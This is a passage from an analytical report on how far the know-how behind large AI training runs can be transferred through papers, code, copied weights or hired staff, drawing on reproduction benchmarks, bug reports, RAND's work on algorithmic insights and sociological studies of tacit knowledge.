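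Some problems are also particular to one cluster of processors. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training models on a brand-new cluster, which made faulty processors more likely. Later, when the cluster opened to other users, each new job had to wait until enough machines were free. No earlier team could have written instructions for those particular faults, though it could have explained how to detect and replace a bad processor. The report also notes that teams have rarely released complete logbooks. Software is also taking over some of the monitoring. Foreman, for example, covered automatic restarts, which spare engineers some of the work that kept the OPT team up at night.

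Large training runs may still depend on tacit knowledge, because developers can't report what they haven't noticed. The OPT team acknowledged this when it referred readers to its code. A better test would be for newcomers to retrain one of these models at full size using only the published material, and to record every time they had to ask for help. Few groups have much reason to pay for that when they can download the finished weights for free.

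## What machine-learning papers leave out, measured

Most machine-learning papers describe experiments far smaller than a large training run, so researchers can repeat them many times and count the failures. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this repeatability to quantify tacit knowledge. They wrote a program that turns papers into working code, then measured how much worse the code became when they removed each of the program's sources of unwritten detail.

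### Tacit knowledge as missing decisions

Anyone who rebuilds a method from a paper has to make many small decisions, such as how to prepare the data. Li and colleagues count a decision as tacit if an AI system can't get it right from the paper alone but can with more material, which they add in stages:

- R₀: the paper itself
- R₁: R₀, plus the papers it cites and their code
- R₂: R₁, plus what happens when the new code runs
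- R₃: R₂, plus papers and code from the wider research community, and what happens when that code runs

If R ⊢ d means that the system can determine decision d from material R, the paper's tacit knowledge is the set

K = {d : R₀ ⊬ d and R₃ ⊢ d}

They call a decision relational if the system can first determine it at R₁, for example when the authors reused a component from a cited paper without describing it. A somatic decision becomes clear at R₂, such as when a training log shows that the settings were wrong. A collective decision needs R₃ because it follows a habit that people in the field seldom state.

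Under this definition, how much knowledge counts as tacit depends on the AI system as well as the paper. A better system might settle more decisions from the same paper alone, so less would count as tacit.

### How the program fills the gaps

The program, PaperRepro, uses an existing language model to do the reading and coding. It works as follows:

1. It finds the cited papers that have public code. The language model ranks them five times by how useful their code would be, and the program keeps a few with good and consistent rankings.
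2. It compares the target paper with each of these and sorts the components it needs into those it can reuse, those it must adapt and those it must write from scratch.
3. It runs the code, reads the error messages, logs and scores, revises the code and runs it again. It stops when the results are close enough to the target or it has used up its attempts.
4. It revises the code again using a list of common practices. To compile the list, it had earlier rebuilt 191 other papers in groups with similar methods. It kept practices that recurred in about half of a group or more and that also improved its results on a separate set of papers.

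For example, a recommendation system called PGL links items that resemble each other. The code for one cited system keeps such links fixed, while the code for another changes them. PaperRepro used fixed links, as PGL's own code does.

### How much each step helped

Li and colleagues tested the program on 40 papers from 2025 or later about recommendation, time series and graphs. They measured the gap between the score of the official code, P, and that of the copy, C:

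gap = |P − C| / max(P, C) × 100%

If the official code scores 0.80 and the copy 0.72, the gap is 10%. A copy that doesn't run counts as scoring zero, so its gap is 100%.

PaperRepro's average gap was 10.0%. AutoReproduce, the best of five rival programs, also takes code from cited papers and had a gap of 34.7%. ReAct, a simple general-purpose agent, had a gap of about 80%, although all the programs used the same language model. PaperRepro's gap varied by task, from 3.3% for long-term forecasting to 25.4% for detecting anomalies.

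The table shows what happened when the researchers removed one step at a time.

| Step removed | Kind of knowledge it was meant to recover | Gap in recommendation (%) | Gap in time series (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Comparing the paper with cited code | Relational | 21.8 | 25.4 |
| Using the list of common practices | Collective | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Choosing the most relevant papers | – | 44.3 | 47.7 |
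| Running and revising the code | Somatic | 49.6 | 52.3 |

These figures do not show what share of the missing knowledge each kind made up. In recommendation, the four increases add up to 109 percentage points, more than the 100 possible, so the steps must overlap. For example, the program might correct the same wrong setting either by reading cited code or by noticing a bad result.

The figure for somatic knowledge is probably too high because it also counts ordinary bugs, such as typing mistakes, which don't come from anything the paper left out. A program that can't run its code can't fix these bugs, and a copy that crashes gets the worst possible score.

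A small gap also doesn't prove that the program made the same decisions as the original authors, because the program revises its code to get closer to the published result and the test then scores it on how close it gets. The ByteDance team behind DAPO passed DeepSeek's score, apparently with different settings, and a program could do the same. Better evidence comes from the experts who read the code and rated it for faithfulness to the method, matching settings and completeness. They gave PaperRepro an average of 8.5 out of 10 and AutoReproduce 6.2.

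### Collins's words with new meanings

Li and colleagues use Collins's names for three kinds of tacit knowledge but redefine them. Collins's relational knowledge includes secrets and anything else that people could have written down but didn't, while theirs covers only what the code of cited papers reveals. If a company kept its data filter secret, Collins would call the missing details relational. Under the new definitions, they might be somatic if trial runs revealed them, or not tacit at all if nothing did.

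PaperRepro's repeated runs resemble the Glasgow group's attempts to hang one crystal 20 different ways. They don't involve somatic knowledge in Collins's sense, because that belongs to the human body and PaperRepro has no body.

Collins and PaperRepro differ most in what they mean by "collective". Collins's collective knowledge is the hardest kind to make explicit, whereas PaperRepro writes its version down as a list. Lists compiled with either of two language models improved the results of four models that used them. Knowledge that passes between models as text is explicit by any definition sociologists have used, so most of what the experiment recovered was relational in Collins's sense.

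The redefinition still lets researchers run an experiment in which PaperRepro works again without the cited code, to see how much worse it does. Collins could not do this with the laser builders, because he could not have the same people repeat their work without their telephone calls.

The definition leaves out any decision that the system can't recover even with all the material, so an experiment built on it can't show whether such decisions exist. Some of the remaining 10% gap might come from such decisions, but chance or the program's own mistakes could also explain it.

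### Does releasing the code help?

Authors can avoid many omissions by publishing their code. In a sociology dissertation, *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, Kang (2024) examined whether this helps machine-learning research spread. Kang matched a random sample of about 20,000 papers with code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, with papers on similar topics that had none. After their first repository appeared, the papers with code received about 20% more citations per month.

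This is an effect on attention, and people can cite a paper without running its code. The matching also can't rule out that authors publish code more often when they expect a paper to be popular.

Kang found that citations also depended on the popularity of the code's software framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. This may be because code is most useful to people who already know the tools it relies on.

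People can still get stuck when they use published code. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the problem reports that people post on GitHub as evidence of what prevents them from reproducing results. These reports are like the follow-up calls between laser laboratories, except that later users can read them too.

### AI agents as copiers

Researchers can test large numbers of newcomers by using AI agents, which are language models that can write and run programs over many steps. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 conference without seeing the original code. They divided the work into 8,316 requirements and used a language model to check which ones each attempt met. The best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting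 the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%.

Those models are long out of date. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists a score of 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The page doesn't specify whether the score is for the full test or an easier version that checks the code without running it, so the improvement since 2025 may be smaller than it looks.

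PaperBench is a poor measure of what papers omit, because its organisers gave the agents clarifications from the papers' authors. But the organisers prepared clarifications for all 20 papers, which suggests that even highly rated papers usually leave questions open. The authors could evidently answer at least some of those questions in writing.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, gave four agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and whatever the authors had released with them, without filling in what the papers left out. For each paper, an agent had to reproduce one result that supported the main claim. The best success rate was 41% for papers with code, data and model weights, 27% for papers without weights, where the agent had to train the model, and 15% for papers without code. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of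 the cost, so the strongest agents would probably do better.

Missing code may not explain the whole drop, because authors who don't release code might also write less complete papers or study harder problems. Released code could be misleading, since the files for seven papers gave a setting that differed from the one in the paper.

Agents often failed through haste, and many seem to lack the patience that the Glasgow group learned from their Russian visitor. In 63 of 400 attempts, the agent wrote the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Agents that succeeded usually made such a check before starting a long computation. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed. In PaperBench, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% when the researchers changed its instructions and stopped it from finishing early.

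In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result too far from the published one. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare these with, so they could not tell whether the agent, chance or the paper caused the difference.

In a public challenge in the summer of 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers in 19 days, according to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim it examined in 266 of them. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. As with Weber's detectors, a failed copy could mean that the claim was wrong or that the copy was bad, though here anyone can read the teams' logbooks and rerun their code.

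*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) argues that agents struggle with replication partly because developers have trained them on well-specified problems, whereas replication requires exploring and inferring missing details. The paper describes an agent trained on 310 tasks, each of which is to replicate a figure from a published paper, and so treats filling the gaps in a paper as a skill that agents can improve with practice.

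### What the scores say about large training runs

These tests use far less computing than training a large language model. PaperBench gave each agent one processor. The organisers of the 2026 challenge offered participants $20 of computing credit (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). RECLAIM allowed at most 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI processor. Training Meta's OPT-175B took at least 1.3 million processor-hours, over 13,000 times as many, though on slower processors. Agents in these tests therefore never have to keep hundreds of machines running, or decide what to do when the loss diverges after a month of training.

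Small experiments are also easy to repeat. PaperRepro gained most from running its code and revising it, which a team can do with a small trial model but not with a two-month run. Its list of common practices came from rebuilding many similar papers with public code, and few such papers cover the largest runs. The agents also had a published result to aim for, while the developers of the strongest models disclose much less.

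A high score is therefore good evidence that agents can supply the routine details that papers leave out, but weak evidence that they could manage a large training run. A low score doesn't show that large runs depend on tacit knowledge, because agents also fail by stopping too early.

In its report on GPT-5.2-Codex, a model from December 2025, OpenAI describes a test that is closer to the problems of large runs. It consists of 20 problems from OpenAI's own research and engineering, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day, and some of which affected the outcome of large training runs. The model gets the code and the records of the run and has to explain what went wrong. GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well as an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although it set a new high for OpenAI's models on ten of the PaperBench papers. This is one comparison between two older models on a small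 set of problems, but it suggests that an agent can get better at copying papers without getting better at diagnosing problems in a large project. Even this test gives the model internal code and records that an outsider copying the work would not have.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using agents to write code and run experiments, while people still set priorities and assessed the results. PaperBench and RECLAIM mostly test writing code and running experiments, because their organisers have already decided which results are worth copying and what counts as success.

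## What copied weights, copied code and hired staff each convey

People who rebuild a model from a paper start with only a small part of what its developer has. A hypothetical company might get more, such as the finished weights, perhaps the code and training records, or some of the developer's staff. This company has competent engineers and can rent processors, but it has never trained a leading model.

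The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them cheaper to train. The definition covers both ideas and the code that implements them, but excludes weights, raw data and public machine-learning knowledge.

Someone who obtains a leading model's weights can use the model straight away. An insight is useful only when someone applies it, but they can apply it to many models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think some insights are in some respects more valuable than any single model, provided the recipient has the computing power, data and engineers to use them.

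The table applies this contrast to the imagined company. Its entries are inferences from what each item contains, not experimental results.

| | Weights alone | Weights and the code that runs them | Training code and records as well | Experienced staff but no files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Only after rebuilding the code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adapt it | Once it runs | Yes | Yes, by the developer's own methods | No |
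| Repair it | By trial and error | Software faults and some bad behaviour | Often, by tracing the cause | No |
| Train the next one | No | No | Probably, if it is similar | Yes, after building the tools |
| Know which experiments to try | No | A few hints from the design | Partly, from what the developer tried | Yes, in areas they worked on |
| Computing power still needed | Enough to run it | Enough to run and adapt it | A training cluster | A training cluster, and more for experiments |
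| Data still needed | Examples of any new task | Examples of any new task | The original data or a substitute | A complete training set |

### Weights, and the code that runs them

Helen Toner heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said that a model's weights are so valuable because whoever has them gets the model's abilities without the world-class team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

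Running the model still takes a fair amount of hardware. Toner puts the size of a leading model's file at several terabytes. A three-terabyte file would fill the memory of 38 H100 processors, although newer processors hold more and engineers can compress the weights.

The company would also need code that uses the weights exactly as the developer's code did. The sizes of the blocks of numbers in the file reveal much of the design, but not every calculation the model performs between them. Engineers could try the likely possibilities, which would take longer if the design was unusual.

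Google's Gemma, an early open model, shows how exact the code has to be. When Google released it in 2024, users had the weights, a technical report and several versions of the code, and many still ran it slightly wrongly. The brothers Daniel and Michael Han noticed discrepancies in the loss and spent about a week tracking down the causes. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) lists eight, including these:

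- The model needed a special marker at the start of every text. In a test with a knock-knock joke, it answered "Gemma who?" with the marker and "Knock knock." without it.
- The technical report had a typing mistake in another marker, which ends a speaker's turn.
- One version of the code stored the position of each token in a compact number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192, so the model could not tell which came first.
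- Google's own code rounded the square root of 3,072 from 55.4256 to 55.5. Anyone who calculated it more accurately got slightly different results.
- Some versions used the exact form of a mathematical function called GELU, where Google had used an approximation.

The two forms of GELU never differ by more than 0.001, but the model applies the function in every layer. Han (2024), in *Low Level Technicals of LLMs*, points out that the correct form is whichever one the developer used in training, which is not necessarily the one called "exact".

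Each of these corrections fits in a line or two, so the missing knowledge was easy to write down. It was harder to notice that anything was missing, because a model with such faults still writes plausible text. The Hans could also check their work against code from Google DeepMind, which a company with only the weights could not do.

Having the developer's code doesn't guarantee success either. Microsoft released its Phi-4 model with faults in the file that defines its tokens and in its conversation template, and the Hans at Unsloth corrected both. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison says he had been getting stray markers at the end of the model's answers without knowing why. Gemma 4 may have had similar trouble. *Gemma 4 Mobile Development*, a user's forum post and so a weak source, attributes endless repetition to software that adds the starting marker twice.

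Once the model runs properly, the company can adapt it cheaply. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights W contains about 16.8 million numbers. B and A can be as narrow as eight numbers across, in which case they have 65,536 numbers to train between them, about 0.4% as many. A company can train them with a modest set of examples and far less computing power than the original training run used.

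An organization that copies a model's weights and the code that runs it can train the model out of an unwanted behavior, but it can't tell from the weights or code which data or settings caused that behavior. Soviet programmers similarly got IBM's operating systems to work without understanding why IBM had structured them as it did.

### Training code and records

The training code would give the company the settings and the order of the steps, and the records would show what the developer had tried. The company could look up when a fault first appeared and what had changed just before. But the records, like Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, often wouldn't show whether what the engineers did was necessary.

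A recipient of all this could skip many of the developer's experiments. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The final run may therefore represent only a small part of a developer's spending, though the gap between these figures doesn't measure the cost of discovering the recipe, because DeepSeek could use the same hardware for other models.

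The company would still need training data, which the training code doesn't contain. According to Toner, training sets for leading models include trillions of words of text, examples written by people and rankings of alternative answers. If the company also had the weights, it could use the model to generate some of the missing data. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It can replace some data collection but can't reproduce a whole model.

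With the data and enough processors, the company could probably train a model close to the original. A larger model or a different cluster might cause problems that the records don't cover. The company would then be like someone who has a copy of a weapons designer's code and can calculate an answer for a new design, but doesn't know how much to trust it.

Experienced staff would be most useful at that point. They might remember which ideas failed, which results misled people and which problems are worth another week of work. Without the files, they could not run the old model and would have to rebuild their tools. A few recruits would also know only part of the process, since different people work on the data, the training code and the processors.

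### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. Size is how much it takes to convey an insight, from a few sentences for a tuning trick to tens of thousands of lines of code for a training system. Access is how many people need to know it for their work. Medium is whether it exists in documents, code or weights, or only in people's minds. Observability is how easily outsiders can detect it from the finished system. Transferability is how well it works with other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before other people discover or surpass it.

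Studies of tacit knowledge have mostly been about the medium in which knowledge is held. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that knowledge held only in people's minds can still be small and easy to express. They see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal, and they say some of the most valuable insights could leak in a casual conversation at a party. Toner agrees that such secrets may take up only a few sentences, or even one.

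Some published insights are this short. One is that developers had often been making their models too large, and training them on too little data, for a given amount of computing power. Another is that some models solve more problems if the user adds "let's think step by step" to the prompt.

Both the sociologists and RAND expect knowledge to travel through personal contact, but for opposite reasons. Laser builders visited one another because papers left out too much of what they needed to know. An AI developer might worry about a chat between friends because a secret can be short enough to pass on in conversation. In his later scheme, Collins would call such secrets relational tacit knowledge. One British laser laboratory had also needed just one sentence, which told it that roughly shaped electrodes would do.

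A short insight can also be valuable. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. An insight that halved it would therefore give a developer the equivalent of about eight months of average progress, an advantage that would last until competitors found it too.

An idea that fits in a sentence is valuable only to people who can do the rest of the work. RAND's main example of such an idea is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors published it in a full paper, so its success doesn't show that a rival could have built one from an overheard remark. ByteDance's DAPO team already had DeepSeek's formulas but still had to find out which changes it needed. It made five, each of which can be described in a sentence.

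The evidence for RAND's claim is also limited. It comes partly from a workshop in May 2025, with ten experts in person and ten contributing remotely. Most specialised in various kinds of security, and the report lists only one with expertise in AI research. They were well placed to judge how secrets get out, but less able to say what a recipient could do with them. The researchers' guide for analysing the discussions mentions insights that someone could share in a 30-minute call, and the importance of knowing what does not work. The researchers did not test whether a listener could use what they heard in such a call, or measure how much any particular leak would be worth.

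### Researchers who changed laboratories

Toner says algorithmic secrets frequently move between companies in the heads of researchers who change jobs. Meta made the best-known attempt to benefit from this in 2025, after its Llama 4 model disappointed users. In a memo reported by Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers he had hired for a new laboratory. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and a smaller firm, according to *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025).

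Some of Meta's pay packages reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta evidently thought the people it hired could do something it could not learn from papers. The amounts do not show whether it was paying for know-how they had gained at their old employers or for their general ability.

The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that it scored 89.5% on a test of advanced science questions, compared with 92.7% to 94.3% for three leading rivals, but beat them on a health test. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that over nine months the company rebuilt its methods for initial training. Based on a series of small models, Meta estimated that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

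Much else changed at the same time as the hiring, so this apparent success may not be due to hiring alone. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure. More than 1,000 physicians helped prepare the health data, which may explain the health score better than hiring from OpenAI does. Llama 4 was also a low starting point. Even at the average pace of earlier years, the computing power needed for a given level of performance would have fallen to about a third in the twelve months between the two models.

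Meta published the scores itself, and it had previously used specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to improve its results. *Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, so outsiders can't trace any particular technique to a new employee. Semafor had inferred from the recruits' backgrounds that Meta was building a model that could reason and handle voice and images. Muse Spark could reason and handle images, but rivals already sold such models, and Meta would probably have wanted one regardless of whom it hired.

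Before-and-after comparisons are especially weak evidence when nearly every developer is improving. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, notes that once one developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A laboratory that hired nobody would therefore also look better after a year. A fairer test would compare Meta with a company that had similar money, data and processors but had not recruited from rivals, though such a company is hard to find.

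Later moves make it even harder to tell who learned what from whom. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz returned to OpenAI in 2026 after a period at the start-up Thinking Machines, then joined Meta in August. Andrew Tulloch had also gone from Thinking Machines to Meta, and was leaving by September. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its new open models and assistant. Meta may have kept what Tulloch knew in its code or among his colleagues, or it may discover gaps only when it trains its next model.

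### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

Advanced chipmaking is a clearer case, because far fewer people have the relevant experience. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on silicon, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype early in 2025. Two people familiar with the project said reverse engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

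Those two people are anonymous, and no similar team tried without ASML veterans. The project also had parts salvaged from older ASML machines, restricted components from Japan and help from state research institutes. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and reassembling components while a camera filmed each desk. The films might record some of what the graduates learn by hand, so that others can study it.

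When Reuters described the prototype, it produced the right kind of light but had made no working chips. It is many times larger than ASML's machine, which is about the size of a school bus. Its main weakness is the optics. ASML gets its optical systems from the German company Carl Zeiss, so former ASML engineers would know how to use the mirrors but not necessarily how to make them. As with nuclear weapons, different groups of specialists hold different parts of the knowledge, so anyone who recruits from only one group may still lack what another knows.

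ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. People close to the Chinese project consider 2030 a realistic date for working chips, which would be five years after its prototype. If they are right, the veterans may be part of the reason, but the Chinese team also knows the technology works and has pieces of finished machines to study.

The forecast is doubtful. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had made no chips by August 2026. Two months later, experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade, though they were mainly discussing a different Chinese company's light source.

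## Which findings hold for large-model training

The findings from lasers, bombs and missiles apply to AI only where the same causes are present. One of those causes is the reason the know-how was not written down, and economists have long disagreed about what that reason usually is.

### Not worth writing down, or not possible to write down

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offered "the skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge. They argue that much of what people call tacit is merely not worth the cost of writing down. In simplified form, if N people would each save an amount s by having instructions that cost c to write, the instructions are worth writing when

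N × s > c

The early laser builders had little reason to write such instructions, because few laboratories wanted them and any savings would have gone to competitors. Cowan and colleagues add that a group may know its manual so well that nobody opens it any more. An outsider watching the group may wrongly conclude that it never had one.

A computer carries out only the steps that someone has specified, so engineers have to codify the whole training procedure before it can run. Sharing the code then takes almost no effort, although a company may prefer to keep it secret. The knowledge that remains unwritten is mostly why the engineers made each choice, which alternatives failed, and what they looked at before they intervened.

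In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) object that Cowan and colleagues fail to separate knowledge about the world from skill. Johnson and colleagues also hold that knowledge loses some of its character when people codify it, and that codifying it is not always progress.

The logbook for Meta's OPT-175B records that engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate when the loss rose, but readers still need skill to judge whether a rise in their own loss calls for the same remedy. Written recipes can also spread poor choices. Meta's team matched the published size of GPT-3 at a time when developers were generally making models too large for their computing power.

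Cowan and colleagues explain most of the gaps in knowledge that people found when rebuilding language models, since someone could have filled them by writing a sentence or a paragraph. Johnson and colleagues better explain why reading such a paragraph would not turn a newcomer into an experienced engineer.

### Rules, conversation and language models

Collins's more basic objection to codification is that no written rule covers every case, so people can apply a rule in the same way only if they belong to a community that shares an understanding of it. Collins and Evans treat the question of whether a replication succeeded as an example of the problem of induction, because someone has to decide which differences between two experiments matter.

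Copying a large model avoids part of this difficulty because a computer can run a program without belonging to any community, whereas nobody could build a laser from a paper without belonging to one. But people still have to agree on whether the new model is as good as the original. This was hard for the OPT team, which could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when it tested GPT-3 itself.

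MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition links whether people can put knowledge into words to whether they can transfer it by impersonal means. That link does not hold for model weights. Nobody can say in words most of what the weights do, yet anyone with the file can copy them exactly, though the file does not contain the developers' knowledge of how to train the next model. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Davies's definition concerns structures inside a system that explain its behaviour, rather than how people pass on skills. If Budding is right, anyone who copies the weights also copies this kind of tacit knowledge.

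Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, doubt that language models can pick up the know-how that experts share mainly by talking. Models learn from the written record, but in their account a new practice, such as mounting the laser's capacitor upside down, spreads first through conversation and is written down only later. Because science keeps producing new practices, the written record is always incomplete.

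Collins and Thorne's main example is a survey in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked their standard method. One called it "professionally done", but they all decided not to follow it up, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. Collins and Thorne think people learn to make such judgments by spending years among specialists. A model might also dismiss the paper because few texts support it, but by that standard it would dismiss every truly new idea.

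The argument fits leading AI developers fairly well, since their newest methods presumably circulate inside the company first. But Collins and Thorne count emails and texts between people who know each other as conversation. A developer can give its own models access to such messages, along with its code and logs, so those models could learn much that an outsider's model could not. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn as Collins did over 45 years, though they think it would still lack a general training in physics.

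Collins and Thorne also make a stronger claim, that models' apparent improvements in reasoning come from changes in the written record or from corrections that people have added. Their evidence is a puzzle that models failed in 2023 and later solved. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts how someone used the Fable AI model in July 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open problem in algebra. Collins and Thorne's claim cannot explain this result, because nobody had written the answer down for the model to learn.

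### Eight findings and what they depend on

The table lists eight findings from the earlier cases, the condition behind each, and whether it holds for training large models.

| Finding | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copiers need contact with a successful builder | Documents leave out something essential | Fails as a strict rule, but contact saves time |
| Originators do not know everything that matters | Testing every feature costs too much | Holds, though copied code carries the unnoticed features along |
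| Copying turns into reinvention | Copiers lack part of the recipe | Holds for work from papers, not for copied files |
| The same specification yields different products | Small differences affect the result | Holds for retraining, not for copied weights |
| Know-how decays when practice stops | The skill belongs to people | Likely, but untested |
| Knowing that a thing is possible shortens the search | Copiers are unsure whether to continue | Holds strongly |
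| Judgment about when to trust the code stays with people | Past tests do not cover the new case | Held in late 2026, but may not last |
| A copier who only follows stays behind | Copying takes time | Holds, but the lag can be short |

### Contact with a successful builder

Laser builders had to visit other laboratories to learn the kind of detail that published code often contains. ByteDance's DAPO team and the students who rebuilt GPT-2 came close to their targets or passed them, apparently without any contact with the original developers, so a competent team with good public material can evidently succeed without a visit.

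However, these cases are a biased sample. Collins interviewed people whose lasers failed as well as people whose lasers worked, but a company that fails to rebuild a language model seldom publishes a paper about it. Nobody knows how many teams have tried without contact and given up. The successful teams also had relevant experience or borrowed code from people who had it. Contact probably matters most for copying the strongest models, because their developers publish the least.

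### What the originators do not know

The makers of Fogbank never found out that they depended on an impurity, because their process usually worked. AI developers can also depend on a choice without knowing it, because testing every choice at full scale takes too much computing time. Testing 20 choices one at a time would mean repeating the training run 20 times. For a model the size of OPT-175B, that would take about 16 million processor-hours even without interruptions, and it would still miss choices that matter only in combination. Developers therefore test most choices on small models and have to assume that the results will hold for large ones.

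This ignorance does less harm to someone who copies the code exactly. If the Fogbank impurity had been a line in a program, everyone who ran the program would have included it without knowing why. Ignorance causes problems when someone changes the code, as when people rewrote Gemma's code and unknowingly made its arithmetic more accurate than Google's.

AI may help developers find out what they don't know about their own work. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied how maths tutors respond to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and drawn up three steps for deciding how to reply. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, examples of novice and expert replies and had it work out the experts' steps. They then tested 456 novices in five groups, and those given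 the model's steps came closer to the experts' scores than those given the interview-based steps.

GPT-4o also did the scoring, so the comparison may reflect its biases, although experienced tutors rated some of the replies as a check. Responding to a child's mistake is also much simpler than rescuing a training run. But AI developers already keep detailed records of what their engineers do, which is the kind of data this method needs. Cowan and colleagues' argument implies that more know-how becomes worth writing down when a tool like this makes it easier to do so.

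### When copying becomes reinvention

Khariton's bomb designers and the DAPO team both had to reinvent part of what they were copying, which took the bomb designers four years and the DAPO team less than eight weeks. How much a copier must reinvent depends on how much the originator left out. The time and money this takes depend on how many attempts the copier needs and how much each attempt requires.

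Someone who copies a finished model's weights and the code that runs them has nothing to reinvent. A team working from a paper has to reinvent some things, but it can cheaply test many ideas on small models and get a score for each. It can also rent processors, so it doesn't need a new industry as Khariton did. These advantages shrink with scale. A full-size run may take two months, so a team that could afford only one at a time would get about six results a year.

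### The same recipe, a different model

Two British laser builders could follow the same design and get different lasers because their parts differed. The problem also occurs in software, where a team that runs the same training code twice can get two different models.

One reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, for example,

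(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

If a computer rounds each result to three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each 0.4 is too small to change the total. Adding the two 0.4s together first gives 0.8, which is enough to round the total up to 101. A training run adds up results from many processors, and the order can depend on the type of processor, how many there are and which finishes first. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a tiny early difference affects every later step. Engineers can often force a fixed order, but this usually slows the run and does not guarantee the same result on another type of processor.

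The other main reason is the random seed, a number from which the program generates its random choices, including the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) measured how much the seed can matter. They took BERT, an early Google language model, and trained it further 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random choices. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

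The researchers then tried sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the 100 versions. Someone who checked only the standard score would have taken any version for a faithful copy of any other. BERT is tiny by current standards, and larger models may vary less, but the result shows that matching a published score is weak evidence that a copy also matches the original in behaviour nobody has tested.

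A recipe can also depend on the cluster its developer used. Suppose a developer trains on 1,024 processors, each of which handles four pieces of text before every update, so that each update uses 4,096 pieces. A copier with 512 similar processors can use half as much text per update, but the published learning rate may then be wrong. It can instead keep the amount the same by having each processor handle two batches of four before every update, though this makes the run take about twice as long. Neither choice helps the copier deal with faults in its own machines, such as those the Salamandra team met on its new cluster.

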